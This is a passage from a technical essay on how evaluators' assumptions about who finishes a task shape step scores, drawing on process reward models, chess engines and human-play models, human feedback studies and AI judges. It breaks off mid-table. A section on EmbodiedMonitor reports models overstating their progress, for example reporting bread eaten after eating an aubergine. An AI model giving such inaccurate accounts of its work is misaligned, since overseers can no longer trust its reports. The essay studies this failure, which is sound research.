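If a weak model solves a problem 40% of the time, but only 30% of the time after a certain step, that step's label is 0.75. A strong model with rates of 80% and 60% gives the same label. Ding and colleagues use this label only near the first step from which every rollout fails, and they leave out problems that the completing model rarely solves.

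Their 7B scorer, trained on labels from a completing model with only 1.5 billion parameters, reached 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as one trained on PRM800K. Adding labels from two more models raised this to 59.1. But the weakness on hard problems remained. On OlympiadBench, the scorer that used a single completing model accepted 45% of sound solutions, compared with 87% for the one trained on human labels.

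To justify the correction, Ding and colleagues define a step's true label as the one an ideal "golden annotator" would assign. Their formula puts this annotator in the completing model's place, so the definition again depends on a continuation policy. A perfect solver couldn't fill this role, because it would notice that 481 isn't prime, recover, and so label the false step correct. The annotator would have to continue flawlessly after a correct step but never repair an incorrect one. No real model behaves this way, which is a good reason to judge the step directly if the goal is to measure correctness.

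### Useless steps and useful mistakes

A correct step may contribute nothing to the solution. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) notes that standard process reward models often give good scores to valid steps that a solution doesn't need. A learner rewarded for every correct step could fill a page with true statements. A process advantage verifier scores a step by how much it helps a prover, so it would give most of those statements no credit.

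One response is to define a useful step without mentioning who finishes the problem. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) does this for formal logic, where a solver can check what follows from what. A valid step is novel if it isn't a tautology, doesn't restate a premise and doesn't already follow from the accepted steps. This rules out padding, but it can also rule out real progress. Suppose Ann is in one of three rooms, and earlier steps have ruled out the first two. "Ann is in the third" already follows, so it isn't novel, even if it is the answer. Because the definition gives no credit for drawing out a consequence of accepted steps, it comes close to assuming a perfect player who sees all consequences at once.

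Judges find it hard to agree on whether a step is useful when they have no formal test. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores the steps of systems that look up documents to answer questions. It reports agreement with a leading model as kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 figure is rough.

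The opposite objection is that a wrong step can be a productive attempt. This objection is weaker when the learner presents the step as only an attempt. In one solution printed by Lightman and colleagues, the model looks for a number whose square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. It tries 3, rejects it because the square is 9, and then finds 5. The first guess fails, but every statement is true. The labelling instructions likewise allowed a high rating for a sensible attempt in what turned out to be the wrong direction. The objection is stronger when a learner asserts something false and discovers the truth only by following it up, because the claim helped but still deserves a low mark for correctness.

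Models that check their own work regularly make errors and then correct them. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three scorers on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with errors that the model later corrected. Acceptance rates were lower for the corrected solutions, falling from 98% to 88% for the first scorer, from 79% to 27% for the second and from 93% to 59% for the third. A scorer that looks for the first error is right to reject a solution that contains one, although Yang and colleagues treat the lower rates as a loss of accuracy.

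One proposal has two rules for scoring the steps after an error. A step that builds on the error is wrong, while one that corrects it or starts a sound new approach is right. A solution can therefore recover from an error, which *The Weakest Link Tells It All* doesn't allow. Allowing recovery suits working notes, but the stricter convention is better for a proof that someone will rely on. Neither convention requires a judge to assume who will finish the solution, because the judge can wait for a correction to appear. But a search procedure that must decide now whether to drop the attempt needs an estimate of how likely this learner is to notice the mistake.

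### Milestones need weights

An evaluator that only checks whether each step contains an error doesn't have to consider who will finish the work. To score how far along the work is, it has to combine its marks for the steps, and choosing how to weight them raises the question of who will finish again.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a language model to sort the steps of correct solutions into five categories. Useful steps carry no penalty. The penalty weights for the others are 0.05 for mechanical computation, 0.20 for redundancy, 0.25 for needless backtracking and 0.40 for an error. The categories describe the steps, but a good choice of weights might depend on the learner. Routine computation may deserve much more attention in a model that often gets it wrong than in one that never does.

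Checklists for computer tasks have the same problem. Suppose an expense claim has four milestones, and two agents have the following chances of completing each one after reaching it.

| Milestone | Agent X | Agent Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log in | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Find the right form | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Read the amounts from the receipts | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Submit | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Agents X and Y each complete the whole task about 22% of the time. Once they have logged in and found the form, a checklist with equal weights gives each a score of 50%, but X now has a 27% chance of finishing and Y an 81% chance. The scores are the same because equal weights don't reflect how hard the remaining part is for each agent.

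Better weights can fix this for one agent at a time. If $p_i$ is an agent's chance of completing milestone $i$, its chance of finishing is the product of the $p_i$ that remain. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a checklist can follow the forecast if its weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\log p_i}{\sum_j \log p_j}$$

A milestone gets no weight if the agent always completes it and a lot if the agent usually fails it. For X, reading the receipts gets 79% of the weight and finding the form gets 7%. For Y, the two weights are swapped. After the first two milestones, the weighted score is 14% for X and 86% for Y. Equal weights would follow the forecast only for an agent that found every milestone equally hard.

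## Does best-play value predict results for weaker players? Evidence from chess

Chess has the records needed to test how well a best-play score predicts results for players who fall short of best play. Chess programs, called engines, are far stronger than any human and can score any position. Public databases hold hundreds of millions of games between rated players, and a higher rating means a stronger player. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000. A player rated 400 points above the opponent should score about 0.91 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

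### How an engine scores a position

The documentation for Stockfish, which most experts consider the strongest engine, describes the search behind its scores. The engine tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, and gives each position where it stops a numerical evaluation. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for it. If $e(s)$ is the evaluation at the end of a line and $s'$ is the position after a move, the score is

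$$v(s) = \begin{cases} e(s) & \text{at the end of a line} \\ \max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

A complete search would give the minimax value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly and the two-player version of $V^*$. A complete search is impossible for most positions, so Stockfish drops most moves that look bad and searches important ones more deeply. At high depths, version 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. It therefore misses some short checkmates that a full search would find.

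Engines traditionally report scores in pawns or centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. Stockfish's developers now tie this scale to results, so that a score of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning and 0.0 means an almost certain draw, with equal chances of winning and losing. They fitted these chances to games that Stockfish played against itself, so although the search assumes perfect play, the percentages describe results between two copies of Stockfish.

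The chess site Lichess also uses Stockfish's scores, but it converts them using games between players rated about 2300. Its formula simplifies to

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

where $c$ is the score in centipawns. An advantage of 100 centipawns becomes 59%, and 300 becomes 75%. When Stockfish plays itself, 100 centipawns is already worth about 75% of the points, because it wins half the games and should draw nearly all the others. A Lichess blog post, *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, points out that the site's curve underestimates how often grandmasters win from good positions in slow games.

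Lichess grades each move by how much it lowers the Win%, and tells users that "good moves don't exist" because a move can only preserve a player's chances or reduce them. That is true for a perfect player, whose best move always leaves the chance of winning unchanged. But a 2300-rated player sometimes finds a better move than usual, which raises their real chance of winning. Lichess therefore measures moves against perfect play but expresses the loss on a 2300-rated player's scale.

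A separate curve for each rating would correct the average forecast, but any rising curve would still rank positions in the same order as the engine. It would also give the same forecast to two positions with the same score, even if one is much harder for people to play.

### Positions that are equal only for the engine

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examines 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scores within 10 centipawns of zero after a deep search. Players reached these positions 16.1 million times in a large sample of Lichess games from October 2025. Two copies of Stockfish would draw almost every game from them, but the Lichess players drew only about 4% to 6%, depending on their ratings.

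Park calculated a skew for each position, the difference between White's actual average score and the score expected from the players' ratings and the time limit. Because some of these differences were bound to be due to chance, Park randomly assigned accounts to two groups, kept only games between players in the same group, and measured every skew separately in each group.

Skews in one group predicted skews in the other with a slope of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74). If a position favoured White by one point more than its opening's average in the first group, it favoured White by about 0.69 points more in the second. Chance alone would give a slope near zero, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings within openings gave a slope close to the observed one. Sampling noise lowers the slope, which rose to 0.94 for the 150 most popular positions. The slope was 0.90 when Park used the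 October skews to predict those of June 2026.

The skew is usually small, with a median of about two percentage points. Some positions favour White and others Black. In 71 positions, the skew was at least five points in the same direction in both groups, worth about as much as a 50-point rating advantage. These include both sharp gambits and quiet setups, and they were somewhat more likely than the rest to have a single move that stood out as best in the engine's analysis.

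Players rated below 1500 also tended to agree with players rated above 1800 about which positions favoured which side, with a rank correlation of 0.40 despite noisy measurements. A correction learned from one group of players should therefore be somewhat useful for another.

The clock times fit the results. In positions with large skews, the favoured side took about 2.5 seconds to move and the other side 4.2, after adjustment for move number and time limit. The position may be harder for the slower side, or the favoured side may have prepared the line at home.

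Park can't separate these explanations with this data, because players choose their openings. Comparing positions within the same opening removes differences between openings, but the people who choose one line may still differ from those who choose another. So Park doesn't claim that the positions cause the skews, and leaves that question to a companion study that assigns positions at random.

Past results from a chess position can forecast future ones, whatever caused them, as long as the same kinds of players keep reaching the position. The cause matters in training, because a learner steered into a position where others scored well may lack the preparation that made them successful.

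### Exact values and human mistakes

Even after a deep search, an engine's score is an estimate. A tablebase gives the exact minimax value for positions with few pieces. Its makers start from positions where the game is over and work backwards through all the others, recording whether each is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. Tablebases for up to six pieces are fairly manageable in size, but a seven-piece version takes more than a hundred terabytes, so tablebases don't cover most of an ordinary game.

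In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used a six-piece tablebase to check 24.6 million moves from amateurs' online games and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's best players. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the position's exact value, for example by turning a win into a draw. They left out lost positions, where no move can make the value worse.

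As a measure of difficulty, they used the share of legal moves that are blunders, $\beta$. This is also the chance that someone moving at random would blunder. They found that a simple model captures how real blunder rates rise with $\beta$. If a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, the blunder rate is

$$\frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

The best-fitting $c$ was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. The table shows the blunder rates these values imply.

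| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

If all three positions are theoretical wins, the tablebase gives them the same value, although an amateur is about fifty times as likely to throw away the win in the last position as in the first. Yet $\beta$ also comes from the tablebase. We can tell how easily a player can go wrong in a position from the best-play values of the positions one move later, but not from the position's own value.

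Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict blunders in a sample where half of the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model given only the difficulty of the position was right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for one given only the players' ratings and 53% for one given only the time left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty didn't improve on 75%. When they looked at one exact position at a time, which held difficulty constant, ratings alone gave 62% accuracy.

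Skill matters much more over a whole game than these figures suggest. Suppose a player faces ten positions in a row where half the legal moves are blunders. Under the model, an amateur avoids blundering in all ten 52% of the time, and a top player 91% of the time. The value of a position depends on all the moves still to come, so small differences in error rates can produce large differences in value.

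In several common positions, higher-rated players blundered as often as lower-rated ones, and in a few they blundered more, so an evaluator can't assume that every position gets easier as the player improves. The amateur results come from endgames, mostly in very fast games, and skill, time and difficulty may matter to different degrees in other positions or slower games.

### Turning an advantage into a win

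Mistakes should do the most damage when one side has an advantage and needs several good moves to keep it. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) compared games between copies of Stockfish limited to a rating of 1500 with games between Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520. Keren adjusted Stockfish's forecasts to fit the weakened engine's results, then recorded White's final score in games that reached a given forecast. The table gives the averages.

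| Forecast for White | Engine, from move 15 | Humans, from move 15 | Engine, from move 30 | Humans, from move 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The humans scored about 0.08 less than the engine forecast on average, and 0.17 less with the largest advantage at move 30. But they did better whenever the forecast was higher. The forecast is therefore usually a good guide for choosing between a large and a small advantage for these players, but it overstates their actual chances, by more as the advantage grows.

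Some of the gap may come from the ratings. Stockfish's 1500 rating and Lichess's 1500 rating are based on different pools of opponents, and such ratings are hard to compare, according to Stockfish's documentation. So the limited engine may have been the stronger player.

A study of professionals suggests that the ratings aren't the whole explanation. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, compared more than 100,000 tournament moves with the choices of an engine of roughly human strength, and used a much stronger engine to judge both. The professionals' departures from the weaker engine's choices tended to be worse moves when they were ahead and better moves when they were behind. So people can be as strong as an engine overall and still play worse than it when they have an advantage, which is what Keren found among amateurs. Departures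 weren't generally mistakes, and quick decisions were associated with more departures but better performance.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, looks at the difficulty of following an engine's main line, the sequence of best moves behind its score. In Barthelemy's model, a player's chance of finding the best move depends on the gap $\Delta$ between its score and that of the second-best move:

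$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

A player with a smaller $\Delta_0$ can detect finer differences. Barthelemy sets it at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. If the gap is 50 centipawns at each of the next eight turns, counting both sides' moves, a beginner finds the whole line about 2% of the time and an expert about 95%.

Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from a world rapid chess championship. At the average difficulty for beginners, the chance of finding the next eight moves was roughly 1% to 2%. About 64% of the positions were within 100 centipawns of equality, and these were the hardest for the modelled experts.

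These calculations describe imagined players, and no beginners took part. They may also make the engine's scores look less useful than they are. A small gap means that the second-best move is nearly as good, so a player who leaves the main line there loses little. The model also treats a large gap as easy to see, which is true of an obvious recapture but not of a hidden sacrifice. The blunder share used by Anderson and colleagues avoids the problem with small gaps because it counts only mistakes that change the result with best play.

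### Replacing the perfect player with a human one

A more direct way to forecast human results is to train a model on games played by people of a given strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks. Each network trained on 12 million Lichess games from a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900, and learned to predict the next move and the chance of winning. The move prediction estimates the policy of players in that band, and the win prediction estimates the value of a position under that policy.

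At their best, the Maia networks predicted the human move about 52% of the time. Versions of Stockfish limited to different search depths predicted it 33% to 41% of the time. Each Maia network was most accurate for players close to its own rating band, whereas every version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones. Limiting an engine's search makes it weaker, but doesn't make it play like a weaker human.

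Later models take the players' ratings as an input, so one network can cover many levels. Maia-2 sorts both players into 11 rating categories, according to *Playing Dumb* (2026). *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which processes the moves of a game much as a language model processes text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared the models on about 884,000 positions from human games.

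| Model | How it represents skill | Human moves predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maia | A separate network for each band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 11 categories for each player | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | A continuous scale for each player | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | A continuous scale for each player | 57.1% |

An evaluator needs to forecast results, which a model that predicts moves well may not do. Allie was also trained to predict who would win, with only the outcomes of human games as labels. Its forecasts were about as accurate as Stockfish's and sometimes better, although it was never trained on which moves were best. But Allie's forecasts use both players' ratings and Stockfish's don't, so the comparison can't show which one evaluates the position itself better for human play.

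The earlier Maia work also tested whether networks can predict mistakes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and they balanced the test so that guessing would be right half the time. Their best network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the clock and the engine's score. For positions that many people had faced, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of them would blunder.

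Networks trained specifically to predict blunders did far better than Maia's move predictions, which had been tried first. A model that often predicts the next move correctly may therefore still be bad at predicting when players will blunder. Rollouts from such a model could have the same weakness, since a single uncommon mistake can decide a game.

A human's chances also depend on the time left to think, which has no effect on the minimax value. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a move-prediction model that takes the clock into account. Its accuracy was 1.34 percentage points higher than Maia-3's overall, and 4.92 points higher when players were very short of time. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Maia-3's training data left out moves made in time trouble. But shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 of the 4.92 points,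 which shows that the new model was using the clock. An evaluator for human players, or for an AI agent with a limited budget, should treat the remaining time as part of the state.

Researchers have also used models of human play to study how engines can cooperate with weaker partners.

### What changes without an opponent

Most tasks for AI systems have no opponent, and this probably makes best-play scores less accurate for weak learners than they are in chess. Suppose a chess position is a draw with perfect play, but White must find a hard move to avoid losing. If White finds such moves 70% of the time and the rest of the game is easy, White scores 0.35 on average instead of 0.5. If Black must then find an equally hard move to avoid losing, White's average rises to

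$$0.7 \times (0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1) = 0.455$$

The two players' mistakes mostly cancel, so the perfect player's 0.5 is a reasonable forecast again.

If a proof requires two hard steps and the learner finds each one 70% of the time, its chance of success is 0.49, while the best-play value is 1. A proof has no opponent whose mistakes could help the learner, so the learner's value can never be higher than the best-play value, and every weakness lowers it. Park's median skew of two points is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in proofs or computer tasks. Keren's results may be a better guide because they involve a player who still has to secure the win, but even those players had opponents who sometimes made mistakes that helped them.

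Minimax scores also assume a perfect opponent. Anderson and colleagues note that a player choosing between two drawn positions may do better with the one that is harder for the opponent, so the best play against a real person can differ from the minimax choice. This complication doesn't arise in a proof, because there is no opponent to respond to the learner's weaknesses.

Chess players can't take moves back, but many mistakes in proofs and computer tasks can be undone. Counting the wrong next steps in such tasks would exaggerate the difficulty unless the count included only mistakes that are hard to undo.

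Developers could still borrow Park's test. They could collect states to which an evaluator gives the same score, have the learner finish the task from each one many times, and check whether the differences in success reappear in a second batch of attempts. Because they can choose the starting states, they would avoid the problem of players selecting their own openings. Developers can generate the attempts themselves for an AI learner, but building an equivalent of Maia for people would be harder because few tasks have millions of recorded attempts by people of known skill.

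## Whose competence human and AI judges assume in practice

Unlike chess engines, human and AI judges come with no documentation explaining how they arrive at a score. People who rate a learner's steps rarely state whose future play they are assuming, and may never have decided. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare human trainers to a sports coach, who can help athletes improve without being able to match their performance. A coach who calls a pass good might be picturing how an ideal team would continue, or just noticing that the pass was better than this player's usual ones.

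### Three models of human feedback

Researchers who want a machine to learn from such comments have to guess what the comments measure. In TAMER, an early method, a trainer gives a number after each action, and the learner predicts these numbers and takes the action with the highest prediction. It never adds up future scores, so the trainer's number must already account for the rest of the task. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, therefore interpret TAMER's feedback $f$ as examples of the optimal value:

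$$f(s,a) \approx Q^*(s,a)$$

A given action in a given state should then earn the same number however the learner currently plays.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose a different method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as the learner's own advantage:

$$f(s,a) \approx A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The trainer can't see the learner's policy $\pi$ directly, so they have to estimate it by watching the learner act. If the trainer's scores equal the advantage on average, they can replace the advantage in the policy gradient, and training converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

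Under this model, feedback changes as the learner's behavior changes. The novice from the two-move example earns +0.20 for moving to A while it picks A half the time. Once it always picks A, its value at the start is 0.50, so moving to A earns 0 and moving to B earns −0.40. Trainers do tend to give less feedback as training goes on, although MacGlashan and colleagues note that the cause may simply be fatigue.

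A mediocre action can go from being praised to being blamed as the learner improves. Suppose three actions are worth 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The middle action earns about +0.4 while the learner almost always takes the worst action, but about −0.4 once the learner almost always takes the best one. TAMER would treat these two scores as conflicting measurements of one fixed number.

The third model covers comparisons instead of scores. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and picks the better one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people choose by regret, the amount by which a segment $\sigma$ falls short of the best possible play:

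$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The chance that a person prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is then

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}(\sigma_2)}}$$

In TAMER and the regret model, evaluators judge a move as if a perfect player will finish the task, while in COACH they judge it as if the learner will. A trainer who fits TAMER scores the novice's moves to A and B the same, and a judge who fits the regret model has no preference between them. A trainer who fits COACH praises the move to A and scolds the move to B.

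### One step by three different dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on the learner. They had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route.

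Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The dog walked the course three times. In the first two rounds it behaved as described, and in the third it always took the detour. The researchers compared ratings of the third round's first step, which was identical for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
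| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad: through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's past behaviour and punish it otherwise. Ratings of the bad dog differed significantly from those of each of the other two dogs, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. A trainer who always scored by $Q^*$ would have given all three dogs the same rating.

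The results don't fit COACH's formula exactly either. The alright dog did what it always did, so its advantage was zero, but people gave it a clearly negative rating. They may have been disappointed that it hadn't improved, or they may have judged it partly against an ideal standard.

The experiment also leaves open who people thought would finish the walk. Feedback can depend on the learner because the standard of comparison changes, even if the assumed finisher is always perfect. Such a trainer would give

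$$f(s,a) \approx Q^*(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,Q^*(s,b)$$

This score also rewards a bad dog for taking the detour. When MacGlashan and colleagues show how praise can turn into blame, they assume the learner already plays perfectly in every other state. The perfect player finishes throughout their example, and the only thing that changes is what the action is compared with.

To separate the two explanations, the trainer would have to rate a step that is good for a perfect player but bad for this learner, such as the novice's move to B. COACH gives that move −0.20, while the formula above gives it 0 because a perfect player wins from both A and B.

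### Preferences between short drives

Knox and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk participants, who compared segments from a delivery task on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Either one ended the task. Each move subtracted 1 point on a white road and 2 on brick. A coin added 1 point, and a roadblock subtracted 1.

The main alternative to regret was partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment, which most earlier work had assumed people use. It ignores what happens after the segment ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a wall and another that swerves away from one with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it hasn't crashed yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

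The regret model predicted the participants' choices better than partial return did. It also produced better results when the researchers inferred rewards from the choices and trained a policy on those rewards. People therefore seem to consider where a segment leads as well as the points collected along the way.

But the study doesn't show that they imagine perfect play afterwards. Suppose a driver is five squares from the goal and loses 1 point per move, and a perfect driver needs one move per square. Moving two squares towards the goal has a regret of 0. Moving two squares away has a regret of 4, because the driver has used two moves and is now two squares further from the goal. Partial return is −2 for both, so it predicts no preference.

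If the judge instead expects a clumsy driver who needs two moves per square, the driver's value starts at −10. Two moves towards the goal raise the expected total to −8, and two moves away lower it to −16. The judge still prefers the first segment, now by 8 points instead of 4. In a simple task like this, a judge who assumes a clumsy driver and one who assumes a perfect driver will usually make the same choice, so beating partial return is weak evidence for either assumption.

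Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model requires people to recognise the best play when they see it, and that people will be worse at this in areas they know less about. The formula uses the true $V^*$, so it is most likely to fail on hard tasks where the judge is not an expert.

### Changing the standard people use

People can also learn to judge by a different standard. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards either regret or partial return in the same kind of delivery task. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They tried three methods, each with a control group:

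- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each segment's regret or partial return, but nobody told participants to use it. After the researchers removed unreliable participants, 43 people had seen regret, 39 had seen partial return, and 42 had seen neither. Each judged 35 to 50 pairs.
- **Teaching the calculation.** Participants learned to work out one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs without seeing the numbers. Each group had ten people.
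- **Changing the question.** The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question that hinted at one of the two standards.

Displaying the numbers and teaching the calculation both moved people significantly towards the intended standard, whichever it was. The new questions did too, but their effect was significant only for some standards in some settings.

The training didn't always carry over to new tasks. In a follow-up, participants learned a standard in the delivery task and then judged segments from a space-themed game with different rewards. Those who had learned partial return still used it, but those who had learned regret showed no significant shift towards it. They also reported more trouble concentrating and applying the standard, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that using regret was too tiring. Partial return only requires adding up visible points, whereas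 regret requires judging how well a perfect player would do from a given state, here in an unfamiliar game.

A person's scores therefore depend partly on the instructions and on how hard the intended standard is to apply, so they don't reveal a fixed human habit of assuming the same level of competence in whoever finishes the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people two standards, one that assumes a perfect finisher and one that ignores the future. They didn't test whether people can learn to judge for a weak finisher. They mention a related model by Marklund and Van Roy that doesn't assume an optimal policy, but leave it to future work.

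### When an AI judge calls a goal feasible

Some of the most suggestive evidence about AI judges comes from asking them whether a subgoal is feasible. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected over 67,000 human labels on agents' attempts at 305 computer tasks, which they divided into 2,814 subgoals. For each step, annotators marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The researchers then gave language models the whole attempt, including every screenshot, and asked for the same labels.

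People marked 15.3% of cases infeasible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% when it answered without reasoning and 5.1% at its maximum reasoning effort. Even if people agreed with all of its marks at maximum effort, it would have missed two thirds of the cases people marked infeasible.

The table shows how well the judge agreed with the human labels. The measure averages F1 over the "yes" and "no" answers, so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. The last column shows how well a second person agreed with the first.

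| Label | Sol, no reasoning | Sol, maximum effort | Second person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which subgoal | 94.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasible | 67.5 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Advanced by this step | 69.5 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completed by this step | 67.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

One explanation is that a judge that thinks longer finds more routes to the goal and gives credit for them, whether or not the agent would find them. Wang and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell an impossible subgoal from one for which nobody has yet found a practical method. An option may seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. If so, extra reasoning moves the judge's score closer to $V^*$ and further from the agent's own chance of success.

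The rival explanation is that the judge misreads the screen. It may overlook a greyed-out button or an error message, or notice one and then discount it. The table is some evidence against a general vision problem, since extra reasoning made the judge much better at recognising completed subgoals. But Wang and colleagues scored each label only where the judge had got the earlier labels for that step right, so the completion scores may cover easier cases. It may also be harder to notice that something is missing than to see that a file now exists.

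The comparison is harder to interpret because people and the judge received different instructions. The guidelines told people to assume that the agent "continues taking appropriate actions", so they too assumed a competent agent would do the remaining work. The judge's prompt didn't define "feasible". The guidelines also said that creating a substitute for a missing file doesn't normally make the subgoal feasible. The judge didn't receive this rule, so with more time to think, it may have come up with more workarounds that the rule excludes.

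People also had to mark a step infeasible by default if it served no subgoal, whereas the judge was asked to name at least one subgoal per step where possible. This could explain part of the gap between people and the judge, but it doesn't easily explain why the judge's own figure fell from 9.7% to 5.1%, because its prompt was the same at every level of effort.

Restarting several agents from the disputed states would help settle the disagreement. If a strong agent completed, within the rules, a subgoal that people had marked infeasible, the judge would have been right that a route existed. If weaker agents kept failing from the same state, the judge's answer would be correct about what the best play could achieve but misleading about what those agents could. Wang and colleagues ran fourteen models on the tasks, but the success rates exclude the subgoals that people had marked infeasible.

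### Optimism about work already done

A judge can also be too optimistic without assuming anything about future play. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to assess their own work while controlling a simulated person in a house. Each model attempted 100 tasks, such as washing the person's face and then eating bread. At each turn, it listed the requirements it had met so far and those it expected to have met by the end. Both lists could be checked against the simulator's data. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered, for example by making the person drop an object.

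In the last third of the attempts, all eight models overestimated their current progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Current progress is the same whoever finishes the task, so the models were mistaken about what they had already done.

Many of the models' mistakes were basic. One model picked up and ate an aubergine instead of the bread and reported progress for both steps, with at least 96% confidence. In another run, the bread fell on the floor, and the model concluded from the empty hand that the person had eaten it. For two of the models, about 70% of the steps they wrongly reported as progress were actions on the wrong object.

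Such mistakes make forecasts too high even when the judge is right about who will finish the task. Suppose an agent is forecasting its own result on a task with four requirements, and it meets each remaining requirement half the time. If it has met two, it should expect to finish with three. If it wrongly believes it has met three, it will forecast 3.5. Someone who saw only the forecast might conclude that it was assuming a more capable agent would finish the task.

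Yang and colleagues found this kind of spillover. When a model wrongly reported progress and also changed its forecast, its estimate of final completion rose by 30.6 points on average, and its forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

Before they started, the models also generally predicted that they would meet almost every requirement. They had done no work yet, so misjudged work can't explain these forecasts. The forecasts may have assumed ideal play, overrated the models' own ability, or failed to allow for the simulator's interference. They fell towards the actual results as the attempts went on, perhaps because the models were correcting their estimates of their own ability. But each task also allowed only a fixed number of turns, so even a forecast for a perfect player would fall once too few turns were left.

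The models still overestimated how much they had completed after the attempt had ended, when no moves were left. They were also optimistic even though each was forecasting its own performance and so knew who would finish the task.

### Naming the finisher in the prompt

A developer can tell the judge who to assume will finish a partial answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, where a judge rates each partial answer from 0 to 100 during beam search. They instruct the judge to estimate the probability of a complete, high-quality answer "if the same policy continues naturally". They also instruct it to lower the score for errors that would be hard to recover from, which also depends on who continues.

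In the terms used here, the prompt asks for $V^{\pi}$. But the judge has to infer what $\pi$ can do from the partial answer, because the prompt doesn't name the model or give its success rate. The judge also sees the grading criteria, but the model writing the answer doesn't, so the judge may consider a missing point easy to add even though the model doesn't know that the point matters.

Zhang and colleagues tried the search on 200 science and 200 medical questions, with two writers and two judges. The table shows the final scores with the better judge, Qwen3-30B. "Small search" generates four continuations per round and keeps one, and "large search" generates twenty and keeps five.

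| Writer and subject | No search | Small search | Large search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
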